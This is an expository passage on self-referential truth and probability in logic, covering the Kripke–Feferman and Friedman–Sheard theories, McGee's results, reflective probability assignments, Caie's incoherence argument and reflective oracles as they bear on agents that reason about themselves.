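The Kripke–Feferman theory (KF), due to Solomon Feferman, gives up necessitation. It adds axioms to Peano Arithmetic that describe truth by the strong Kleene rules. A conjunction is true if and only if both parts are, and its negation is true if and only if the negation of at least one part is. T('φ') is true if and only if φ is, and ¬T('φ') is true if and only if ¬φ is. KF has no axiom requiring every sentence or its negation to be true. Some versions, including the one discussed here, add an axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true, which is enough to prove factivity for every sentence.

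Lines 1 to 4 of the paradox are therefore valid in KF. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, KF proves both λ and that λ is not true. It avoids contradiction only because it lacks the rule of necessitation.

In return, KF recovers Tarski's finite and infinite levels of truth up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Feferman proposed using this one theory, instead of an endless tower of theories, to spell out everything a person implicitly accepts in accepting Peano Arithmetic.

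KF, though, proves both that λ is one of its theorems and that λ is not true, so it refutes the claim "everything KF proves is true". An agent that reasons in KF should therefore rely on φ only if it has a proof of T('φ'), not just of φ.

### The Friedman–Sheard theory and McGee's result

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory (FS), published in 1987, keeps necessitation but drops factivity as an axiom. Truth in FS follows the classical rules for all sentences, including those that contain T. In particular, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not. FS also has the converse of necessitation, which allows φ to be inferred from a proof of T('φ'). This rule doesn't apply when T('φ') is only an assumption, so FS lacks the general implication T('φ') → φ.

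FS proves that exactly one of λ and ¬λ is true, but not which one. It proves a sentence if and only if it proves that the sentence is true, so it avoids KF's problem of proving a sentence and also proving that the sentence is not true. But FS is much weaker than KF and recovers only the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy.

FS also has a stranger defect, which follows from a result Vann McGee published in 1985. His proof uses a series of sentences in which γ₀ is a sentence γ, γ₁ is "γ₀ is true", γ₂ is "γ₁ is true", and so on. The diagonal lemma lets us choose a γ equivalent to "some sentence in this series is not true".

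1. Suppose γ fails. Then every sentence in the series is true, including γ itself.
2. Since γ is true, so is its equivalent, "some sentence in this series is not true". By the classical rules, there is then a number n for which "γₙ is not true" is true.
3. By the rule for negation, "γₙ is true" is not true. But this sentence is γₙ₊₁, which contradicts line 1. So FS proves γ.
4. By necessitation, FS proves that γ₀ is true, then that γ₁ is true, and so on for each number.
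5. Yet γ, which FS proved at line 3, implies that some sentence in the series is not true.

FS is therefore ω-inconsistent. It does not prove a contradiction, because no single proof covers all the cases in line 4.

The consequences are milder than for the furnace controller, whose theory proved a false claim that a program would stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all the arithmetical theorems of FS are correct. Claims about whether programs stop are arithmetical, so an agent that uses FS to reason about valves and furnaces would not make this error. It would go wrong with a plan such as "go through the series and correct the first sentence that is not true", because FS proves that the series contains such a sentence but also proves, for each sentence in the series, that it is not the one.

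The defect matters more when another agent has to approve an agent that uses FS. Suppose we add the soundness principle for FS to FS, as the towers of theories do for PA. We can prove in arithmetic that, for every k, FS proves "γₖ is true". The new theory therefore proves that every sentence in the series is true, which contradicts γ. So a consistent extension of FS can't include the soundness principle for all of FS's theorems, although it can include it for the arithmetical ones. KF does not have this problem, because its axioms hold in a model built on the ordinary numbers.

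Neither theory removes the Löbian obstacle. In both, T('φ') and φ are equivalent for arithmetical claims, so by Löb's theorem an agent still can't show in general that if it later proves a claim to be true, the claim holds.

### Belief predicates in AI

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief can drop factivity, but Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that this is not enough to avoid the Kaplan–Montague paradox. In Bolander's version of the result, the agent believes arithmetic and logic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and believes that its beliefs are true. It can then derive lines 1 to 4 within its own beliefs, with "I believe" in place of "is true". It comes to believe that it does not believe λ, and so it believes λ. If the agent also believes, for each thing it believes, that it believes it, then its beliefs are contradictory.

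Many researchers responded by going back to operators. In *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), Donald Perlis argued that operators are no safer than predicates once the language has the same means of self-reference.

Perlis had earlier suggested changing the rule for truth itself. To apply the modified rule to φ, we first replace each "ψ is not true" in φ with "the negation of ψ is true". For the liar sentence λ, the modified rule implies only that λ is true if and only if ¬λ is true, which does not lead to a contradiction.

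Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque (1986) instead kept the principles of knowledge and belief but limited which sentences can replace φ. They allow only *regular* sentences, in which "know" always applies to a particular quoted sentence that is itself regular. With this limit, both the principles behind the Kaplan–Montague paradox and those behind Thomason's result are consistent. The robot can reason about "I do not know whether the striped block is on the floor", and about knowing that it does not know this, but it cannot apply the principles to "I know nothing about the striped block", because there "know" applies to a variable that ranges over sentences. Bolander points out that an operator could express everything that regular sentences can.

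Bolander extends the result to *protected* sentences. In these, "know" may apply to a variable, but only inside a claim of the form "for every x that passes test α, ...", where α can be carried out in arithmetic and only regular sentences pass it. A liar-type sentence produced by the diagonal lemma is not protected, because its test picks out the sentence itself, which is not regular. Bolander proves that even the full rule T('φ') ↔ φ is consistent when φ is protected.

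The robot can therefore still do much of its introspection. For each protected sentence, it can know whether it knows that sentence. It can also reason about "I have no contradictory regular beliefs" and about another agent's ignorance of cool jazz. It can describe its own ignorance of the striped block as "I know no basic fact about the striped block", where a basic fact is a simple statement such as "the striped block is on the floor" or its negation. The broader claim "I know no sentence about the striped block that does not mention knowledge" would be false, since the robot knows by logic that the block is either on the floor or not.

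The robot can still write "I have no contradictory beliefs" or "some of my beliefs are false" without limiting which beliefs it means, but the theorem does not guarantee that it can safely apply the principles to these sentences. Bolander notes that protected sentences have two levels, since they generalize only over sentences that do not generalize about knowledge. This brings back a small form of the hierarchy. Bolander also reports that a modest widening of the test α makes the theory inconsistent, so the hierarchy is hard to remove.

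McGee showed in 1992 that there is no single largest consistent collection of instances of T('φ') ↔ φ, so a designer can't simply keep every instance that causes no contradiction. Take an arithmetical sentence A that Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C with C ↔ (T('C') ↔ A). Adding the instance T('C') ↔ C gives T('C') ↔ (T('C') ↔ A), which is logically equivalent to A. This consistent instance therefore proves A, and a similar one proves ¬A. A designer who adds instances until no more can be added consistently could end up with a system that proves false arithmetical sentences.

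### Saying that the liar is not true

Restricting the schemas does not answer one objection to Kripke's approach. The liar sentence λ is not true at any stage, so "λ is not true" seems correct. But within the language this is ¬T('λ'), which, like λ, has no truth value. As Gaifman (1992) describes the difficulty, we seem unable to express a true conclusion without repeating the sentence whose truth we deny, or an equivalent one. Kripke accepts that we have to move to a richer language to express the conclusion, and calls this "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy".

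If a program has to flag every untrue entry in its own log, and the log contains λ, the program can neither certify λ nor correctly state that it is untrue.

Kripke's remedy is to "close off" the truth predicate after reaching a fixed point, by making T false of every sentence that it is not true of. Now ¬T('λ') is true, and the program can flag λ. KF describes this closed-off predicate, which is why it proves both λ and that λ is not true. However, T now describes truth in the language as it was before the change. Truth in the new language would need a different predicate, one level up.

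In *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Halbach and Horsten (2006) avoid asserting λ by using partial logic both for the agent's own reasoning and for the sentences it calls true. Their theory, PKF, fits Kripke's fixed points better than KF does, but it still can't prove that the liar is not true. It is also much weaker than KF, even for theorems of arithmetic that don't mention truth.

Gaifman's solution assigns truth values to particular occurrences of sentences. If line 1 of a page reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true", that occurrence gets no truth value. The same sentence on line 2 can then be true, because the occurrence on line 1 is not true. This would suit a program that numbers its log entries, but the program's general rules about truth would have to keep track of occurrences, since the same sentence could be true in one place and not in another.

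Bolander sees no particularly good reason for an agent to reason about such sentences and would rather exclude them. That seems right for the robot with the blocks, which loses nothing by ignoring λ. It is less convincing for a system that must also report every sentence it fails to classify, since the report would have to come from another program or a richer language. A system that must evaluate every sentence could instead assign λ a probability, but a type-free probability predicate has its own liar sentences.

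## Probabilities in place of truth

A system that acts in the world must usually do so under uncertainty, so it needs probabilities anyway. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász also use them to handle self-reference. Their language replaces the truth predicate with a symbol for the system's own degrees of belief, which the system can describe to any precision short of exactness.

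The paper excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* argues against truth-value gaps because a language with gaps has no predicate for "undefined" and no limit on how many sentences are undefined. This was the difficulty with the program that could not report the liar sentence in its log as untrue. With probabilities, every sentence gets a value, and the system can check whether that value is, for example, between 0.01 and 0.99. The paper argues that using probabilities gives up little, since most meaningful assertions already call for them.

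Putting the probabilities in levels would cause the same problem as in the Nixon and Dean example. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) imagines a candidate, Smith, who says during a campaign that he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith will be the next Prime Minister, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is partly about his confidence in that remark.

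### Coherence and the reflection schema

Let P be a function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

- Every logical truth gets 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences get the same number.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

These conditions hold exactly when we can spread a total weight of 1 over the possible models so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. P must also assign probability 1 to the axioms of the system's mathematical theory, and therefore to all its theorems. Sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

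The language also contains a term P('φ'), which is meant to denote the number P(φ). Coherence alone doesn't guarantee that it does. A coherent P could give φ probability 0.9 and give probability 1 to the sentence "P('φ') = 0.2". To exclude this, the paper requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Suppose the system gives rain a probability of 0.7. It must then be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and within every other such interval around 0.7, however narrow. It does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. The schema is type-free because φ may itself contain the symbol P.

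### Two probabilistic liars

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1/2.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the schema, the system is certain that P('G') < 1/2. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. Then the system is certain that P('G') > 1/2, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) = 0. This is a contradiction too.
3. So P(G) = 1/2.

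Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 1/2, the system also assigns probability 1/2 to its own probability for G being below 1/2. But it assigns probability 1 to that value lying between 0.4999 and 0.5001. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes the same behavior for the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The system puts its probability for the statement at almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance that it is slightly lower and a 70% chance that it is slightly higher.

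A stranger case is the sentence H, with H ↔ P('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to P('H') < 1, which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. Hence P(H) = 1, and the system also assigns probability 1 to P('H') < 1. Yet by the schema, it assigns probability 1 to P('H') > r for every rational number r < 1.

No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and any finite set of them is compatible with P('H') < 1. If the largest bound in the set is 0.999, for example, P('H') could be 0.9999. There are therefore models in which all the statements hold and P('H') is less than 1 by an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. P assigns probability 1 to the set of such models.

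Outside the models, P(H) is exactly 1. H is false as a statement about the actual P, yet the system is certain that H is true. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. The system is wrong about its own probability, though by less than any positive rational number.

H also shows why the schema cannot be exact. If the system had to know the exact value of each of its probabilities, then P(H) = 1 would make the system certain that P('H') = 1. That statement is the negation of H, so P(H) would be 0. Since P(H) cannot be below 1 either, no coherent P satisfies an exact schema.

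### Why such an assignment exists

It is not obvious that one P can satisfy the schema for all sentences at once, but we can see how it works for G alone. Suppose someone tells the system that its probability for G is p, and the system then chooses a probability for G that fits this report. The report can state p exactly or consist of all the open intervals that contain p.

| Reported value p | Allowed values of P(G), interval report | Allowed values of P(G), exact report |
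|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A probability p is satisfactory if the system may choose p after receiving a report of p. No p is satisfactory if reports are exact. With interval reports, 1/2 is satisfactory because intervals around 1/2 leave open whether P('G') is slightly below 1/2.

The general proof does this for all sentences together.

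1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give 1 to every axiom of the theory. A is not empty, because any model of the theory provides a member. It is *convex*, which means that a weighted average of two members is also a member. It is also *compact*: every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a member.
2. For each P in A, list every sentence a < P('φ') < b that is correct about P. Let f(P) be the set of members of A that give probability 1 to the whole list.
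3. f(P) is never empty. The theory's axioms don't mention the symbol P, so we can take a model of the theory and let the symbol stand for the function P itself. f(P) is also convex.
4. Suppose P₁, P₂, ... converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onward. From there on, Qₙ gives 1 to the corresponding sentence on the list, so Q does too. Hence Q is in f(P).
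5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, states that under these conditions some P is a member of its own f(P). This P satisfies the schema.

Exact reports fail at step 4. The values Pₙ(φ) can approach 1/2 without reaching it, so a report of exactly 1/2 might be correct about P but wrong about every Pₙ.

### What the schema does not provide

The converse of the schema fails, because the system can be certain that P('φ') is strictly between a and b when P(φ) is not. For example, the system is certain that P('H') is strictly between 0 and 1, but P(H) is 1. A weaker converse holds. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, because otherwise the schema would make the system certain that P('φ') is outside that range. Some readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* were disappointed that the full converse fails.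 One of the paper's authors replied that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either, which seems a fair answer for most purposes.

A more serious limit is that the system satisfies the schema but cannot believe that it does. The statement "if P('H') < 1, then P('P('H') < 1') = 1" is true of the actual P, since P(H) is not below 1. But H is equivalent to P('H') < 1, so a system that is certain of its own coherence treats the statement as "if P('H') < 1, then P('H') = 1". It has to reject this because it is certain that P('H') < 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* distinguishes an outer reflection principle, which we state about P from outside, from an inner one in P's own language. It proves that a P satisfying the outer principle cannot assign positive probability to the conjunction of its own coherence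 and an inner version of the principle.

Because of the infinitesimals, the system can also be certain of a general claim while giving each of its instances probability 0. It is certain that P('H') < 1, and so that P('H') is at most 1 − 1/n for some number n. But for each particular n, it gives probability 0 to the claim that P('H') is at most 1 − 1/n. As Campbell-Moore notes, P therefore badly fails the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "one of 0, 1, ..., n has property F" as n grows. This failure is a probabilistic analogue of ω-inconsistency.

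We might try to repair this by counting only models whose numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every arithmetical sentence then gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An older theory of probability, by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, makes the same restriction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains that an arithmetical formula defining such a P for all sentences would also define arithmetical truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Gaifman and Snir therefore ask for a definition of P only on empirical sentences.

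Infinitesimal errors can change a decision, because an agent may have to divide by them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post considered an agent with two options. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 if a sentence K is false and nothing if it is true, where K is equivalent to "P('K') is below 0.1". K has probability 0.1, so if the choice has no bearing on K, option A is worth 9 on average. But the schema allows the agent to assign an infinitesimal probability to choosing A. The probability of K given A is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the schema does not constrain. If the agent puts that ratio above one half, A looks worse than B, and the agent chooses B, as it expected to.

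Finally, the proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to find one, and no program can compute one. Suppose a program printed a number above 1/2 for every sentence that Peano Arithmetic proves and below 1/2 for every sentence it refutes, and let S be equivalent to "the program prints at most 1/2 for S". Peano Arithmetic can verify the program's output by calculation, so it proves S if the number is at most 1/2 and refutes S if it is higher, and the program is wrong in both cases. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* accordingly calls the theory nonconstructive and doesn't present the Löbian obstacle as solved. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later took up Christiano's question whether a distribution could be definable by a formula and reflective about that formula. It also uses Kakutani's theorem, and its distribution is limit-computable, meaning that a program's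 outputs can converge to the right values, but without a known error at any time.

### Exact probabilities with less introspection

A designer could also keep exact probabilities and see how much introspection they allow. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, do this in classical logic. They start from a theory of the rational numbers that includes Peano Arithmetic and add these principles:

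- P assigns sentences single values from 0 to 1.
- A mathematical sentence that does not mention P has probability 1 if and only if it holds.
- "φ or ψ" is at least as probable as each of its parts, and its probability is P('φ') + P('ψ') − P('φ and ψ').
- The probability of "not φ" is 1 − P('φ').
- From a proof of φ, infer P('φ') = 1.

The last principle is necessitation, with "has probability 1" in place of "is true". Together with factivity it would produce the Kaplan–Montague paradox, so the system has to drop factivity, as the Friedman–Sheard theory does. Dropping it is easier to accept for probability than for truth, because it seems natural to give probability 1 to a simple observation, such as that a light is on, even though the observation is not a necessary truth. All the system's theorems are true when its numbers are the ordinary ones, so it needs no infinitesimals.

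The tradeoff is that the system can know very little about itself. *Positive introspection* is the principle that if a system is certain of something, it is also certain that it is certain. Formally, if P('φ') = 1, then P('P('φ') = 1') = 1. Adding this principle as an axiom makes the system inconsistent, by an argument that again uses H.

1. H is equivalent to P('H') < 1. So the system proves that if P('H') = 1, then H is false.
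2. By necessitation, this implication has probability 1. So if the system is certain that P('H') = 1, it is certain that H is false.
3. Suppose P('H') = 1. By positive introspection, the system is certain that P('H') = 1, and by line 2 it is certain that H is false, so P('H') = 0. This contradicts the supposition, so P('H') < 1.
4. That is equivalent to H, so the system has proved H. By necessitation, P('H') = 1, which contradicts line 3.

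*Negative introspection*, the principle that whoever is not certain of φ is certain of not being certain of it, has an even shorter refutation. If P('H') were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of H, so P('H') must be 1. By necessitation the system is then certain that P('H') = 1, hence certain that H is false, so P('H') = 0, a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the converse of negative introspection is also inconsistent with their axioms. The only principle of this kind they can add is the converse of positive introspection, which says that whoever is certain of being certain of φ is certain of φ. They show that adding it is consistent with a model in which every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

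These results are about axioms. Positive introspection might still happen to be true of a system for every sentence, and Cieśliński and colleagues are careful to leave this open. The contradiction arises because an axiom falls under necessitation, so the system must be certain of its own introspection as well as have it. (For a related reason, the system cannot prove in general that its theorems have probability 1.)

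A popular principle about trusting one's own present beliefs fails too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regarded it as uncontroversial that the probability of φ, given that one's probability for φ is a, should be a. For H and a = 1, the principle requires H to have probability 1 given that P('H') = 1. But P('H') = 1 is equivalent to "not H", so H is false on that condition. The principle applies only if the condition has positive probability, so P('H') = 1 must have probability 0. Then "not H" also has probability 0, and H has probability 1. By necessitation, the system is certain that P('H') = 1, which contradicts that condition having probability 0.

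Cieśliński and colleagues also examine a stronger system that includes the Gaifman condition. An adaptation of McGee's argument shows that this system is consistent but ω-inconsistent. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend the weaker system. The verdict is severe, since all the purely mathematical theorems of the stronger system are correct. But the stronger system goes wrong when reasoning about its own beliefs, which is what a theory of type-free probability is for.

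### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. She applies Kripke's stages to a set of possible worlds, each with a measure of how likely the agent there considers the others.

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each color. In the blue and red worlds, the agent knows that the ball is not yellow and assigns each of these two worlds a probability of 1/2. "The ball is blue" gets its truth value at the first stage. At the next stage, "the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds. One stage later, "the agent is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the same two worlds.

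Suppose a sentence is true in worlds with a total measure of 1/3, false in worlds with a measure of 1/3, and still without a value in the rest. Its final probability can't be lower than 1/3 or higher than 2/3. So "its probability is at least 0.3" is already true, "at least 0.7" is already false, and "at least 0.5" has no value yet. If the sentence never gets a value in the remaining worlds, its probability stays a range from 1/3 to 2/3. At the least fixed point, G has no value in any world, so its range is 0 to 1.

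Introspection is consistent here if its condition uses a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least a, then the agent is certain that it is at least a. This holds whenever the agent in each world is certain of its own measure. Paradoxical sentences do not lead to a contradiction, because the statements about their probabilities that would produce one are never true in this sense. If the measures satisfy the usual rule for infinite sums, the upper and lower ends of the ranges also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition. Neither Christiano and coauthors' assignment nor the recommended system of Cieśliński and colleagues guarantees this.

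The drawback is that some logical truths are no longer certain. For the liar sentence λ, the lower end of the range for "λ or not λ" is 0. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) develops an alternative in which the agent's state is a set of probability functions, as in existing theories of imprecise probability. She argues that self-reference is a new reason to allow such states, because someone who insists on precise probabilities cannot simply apply an ordinary semantics to self-referential languages.

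### Whether a rational agent should be coherent

Every proposal so far has kept the laws of probability fixed or loosened them only by using ranges. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that self-reference can make it rational to break these laws. Campbell-Moore's thesis gives an example that needs no liar sentence. Alice cannot hide her confidence from her insecure boss, who will promote her if and only if her *credence*, or degree of belief, that she will be promoted is below 1/2.

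Suppose Alice knows that she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. If she also knows her own credence, it can't be coherent. If it is at least 1/2, she knows that she won't be promoted, so it should be 0. If it is below 1/2, she knows that she will be promoted, so it should be 1.

Caie turns this into an argument about accuracy. Philosophers usually defend coherence by showing that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every possible outcome. Caie objects that Alice should consider only the outcomes that could occur if she had the credences in question. Let x be her credence that she will be promoted and y her credence that she won't. Her inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

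- If x is at least 1/2, she is not promoted, and the total is x² + (1 − y)². It is lowest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is 1/4.
- If x is below 1/2, she is promoted, and the total is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 1/4.

Alice's most accurate credences are 1/2 that she will be promoted and 1 that she won't be, which add up to 1.5. Her most accurate coherent credences are 1/2 for each, with a total inaccuracy of 1/2.

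Campbell-Moore rejects the modified standard because in other cases it requires negative credences, different credences in logically equivalent sentences, or mistaken beliefs about one's own credences. What it requires also depends on how one measures inaccuracy. She suggests that an agent should use its current credences to judge how accurate other possible credences would be. If inaccuracy is measured by squared distance, an agent with coherent credences always expects its own to be the most accurate, so it has no reason to give up coherence. The disagreement seems to be about whether beliefs are like actions. Under Caie's standard, Alice chooses a credence partly for its effect on her boss, whereas a credence is normally supposed to reflect the evidence about what will happen.

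Caie modifies the betting argument for coherence in the same way. That argument normally shows that someone with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows Alice's credence can profit from her whatever that credence is. If it is at least 1/2, the bookmaker sells her a bet that pays 1 if she is promoted, for a price equal to her credence. She is not promoted, so she loses the price. If it is below 1/2, the bookmaker buys the same bet from her. She is promoted, so she pays out 1 after receiving less than 1/2. Either way she loses at least 1/2. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice should not bet at the odds her credences suggest, because here the credence that sets the price also determines whether the bet pays out.

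## Oracles that answer paradoxical questions at random

Alice's boss can defeat any coherent credence she adopts because the boss can read it exactly. Suppose instead that the boss has only a meter that shows "above 1/2" or "below 1/2", and that at exactly 1/2 it shows either with equal probability. The boss promotes her if the meter shows "below". If Alice's credence is 1/2, her chance of promotion is also 1/2, so her credence is both coherent and correct.

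*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) builds a model of computation around a device much like this meter. Programs can query it about the output of any program, including their own. To make this possible, some of its answers have to be random.

### The two reflection conditions

One program can often predict another by running it. This fails if the other program does the same, because each then simulates the other forever. Computability theorists study such limits by imagining an *oracle*, a device that immediately answers every question of a certain kind, even if no program could. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether a given program ever stops, but it doesn't cover programs that consult the oracle. Those require a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle require a still stronger one, and so on, much as in Tarski's hierarchy. *Reflective oracles*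 avoid this series because, as *Embedded Agency* explains, a single oracle covers the machines that use it.

The programs here are *probabilistic oracle machines*. Besides computing in the ordinary way, they can flip a coin with any rational bias and call an oracle O. For now, let us consider only machines that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1. A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p, and it asks, "Does M return 1 with probability above p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. M may call O too, even about M itself. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

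- If M returns 1 with probability above p, O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, O answers 0 with certainty.

If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may give either answer or choose at random with any odds. In every other case, its answer is fixed. For example, if M returns 1 with probability 0.5, O must always answer 1 at p = 0.4999 and 0 at p = 0.5001.

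A machine can therefore find another machine's probability to any precision by repeated halving, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If a threshold equals the probability, either answer works, because the probability is then an endpoint of the remaining interval and later answers close in on it. But no machine can find out this way that the probability is exactly p. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that this restriction is how reflective oracles avoid the paradoxes. The reflection schema for probabilities had the same restriction.

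### The liar machine

Let M be a machine that calls O on the query (M, 0.5) and returns the opposite of the answer. Such a machine exists because the recursion theorem allows M to contain its own text. If O answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.5, M returns 1 with probability above 0.5. O must then answer 1 with certainty, so q = 1, a contradiction.
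- If q is above 0.5, M returns 1 with probability below 0.5. O must then answer 0 with certainty, so q = 0, another contradiction.
- If q = 0.5, M returns 1 exactly half the time. O is then free to answer at random, as it does.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query at random, giving each answer with equal probability, so no deterministic oracle can be reflective. The program faced with the opening question could avoid error only by giving no answer, but the liar machine always returns an output, and the oracle is still right about the probability of each output.

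O's two answers need not be equally likely. Suppose M again calls O on (M, 0.5), but returns 1 with probability 0.3 if the answer is 1 and with probability 0.8 if the answer is 0. M then returns 1 with probability 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q), which is 0.8 − 0.5q.

| Probability q that O answers 1 | Probability that M returns 1 | What the conditions require of O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | always answer 1 |
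| 0.4 | 0.6 | always answer 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | always answer 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | always answer 0 |

Only q = 0.6 is consistent, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.6, and M then returns 1 with probability 0.5. If M asked about the threshold 0.9 instead, the oracle would not need randomness. M returns 1 with probability at most 0.8 whatever the oracle does, so the oracle would answer 0.

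### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one machine at a time, but a reflective oracle must satisfy the conditions for infinitely many machines at once, many of which query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The same theorem was used to obtain the self-referential probability assignment P. Benya_Fallenstein (2014) first proposed a version of the idea for logical formulas in *Topological truth predicates*. Christiano replied that a version for machines would be easier to follow, and that he had discussed one with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013.

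1. Write down two infinite tables. The oracle table gives, for every query, the probability that O answers 1. The machine table gives a number from 0 to 1 for every machine, which is meant to be the probability that it returns 1.
2. Revise the oracle table. The new entry for (M, p) is 1 if M's number is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p.
3. Revise the machine table by looking one step ahead. If M has stopped, its new number is its output. If M's next step is an ordinary one, its new number is the old number of the machine that starts from the resulting state. If M's next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, its new number is the average over the two possible results, weighted by the coin's bias or by the oracle table.
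4. The permitted revisions of any pair of tables form a nonempty convex set. They also behave well in limits, because a number that is strictly above p stays above p if it changes slightly. By Kakutani's theorem, some pair of tables is among its own permitted revisions.
5. In this pair, M's number is at least the probability that M returns 1 within any given number of steps. It is also at most the probability that M does not return 0 within that number of steps. If M is certain to stop, both bounds approach the probability that M returns 1, so the machine table is correct, and by line 2 the oracle is reflective.

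Line 4 depends on O being free to randomize. If O had to give a definite answer when the probability equals p, the only permitted entries would be 0 and 1, and the set would not be convex.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary way to find the oracle for some finite sets of queries. If a set has n queries, and each query's machine calls the oracle at most B times and only on queries in the set, then an equilibrium of a game with n(2B + 1) players gives the oracle's probabilities. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

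### Why the answers must be independent

Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, even if a machine repeats the same query. The proof relies on this at line 3, where a machine's probability of returning 1 depends only on its current state. If the oracle's answers depended on its earlier ones, two machines in the same state could have different probabilities of returning 1.

Independence also affects q, the probability that the oracle answers 1. Suppose M asks about (M, 0.25) twice and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. If the answers are independent, this happens with probability (1 − q)², so q has to be 1/2. If the second answer always repeated the first, the probability would be 1 − q, and q would have to be 3/4.

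If an oracle draws a new random answer each time it is asked, a machine can learn another machine's odds without learning its next output. This matters in *Matching Pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player chooses by asking the oracle a question that it answers at random with equal odds. If the oracle stored its answer and reused it, the second player could ask the same question, learn the first player's choice and do the opposite. The first player would lose every round, even though the oracle's odds made heads and tails look equally good. If the oracle instead draws a new answer for the second player, that answer doesn't reveal the first player's choice, and each player wins half the time.

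### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions without having to simulate the world on its own. Fallenstein and colleagues assume the agent has a program that simulates the outcome of taking action 0 or action 1. This program can call the oracle and may contain other agents. The agent rates each outcome with a number from 0 to 1, called the outcome's *utility*.

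From this program, we can build a machine E that simulates both actions, obtaining utilities u₀ and u₁, and then returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and 0 otherwise. If the average utilities are U₀ and U₁, E returns 1 with overall probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better on average, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good.

The agent asks O whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes the action whose number O returns. If one action is better, the reflection conditions require O to return its number. If the two are equally good, O may answer at random, but then the choice doesn't matter.

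For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent's utility is the payment divided by 20. Then U₀ = 1 and U₁ = 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability 0.375. O answers 0, and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

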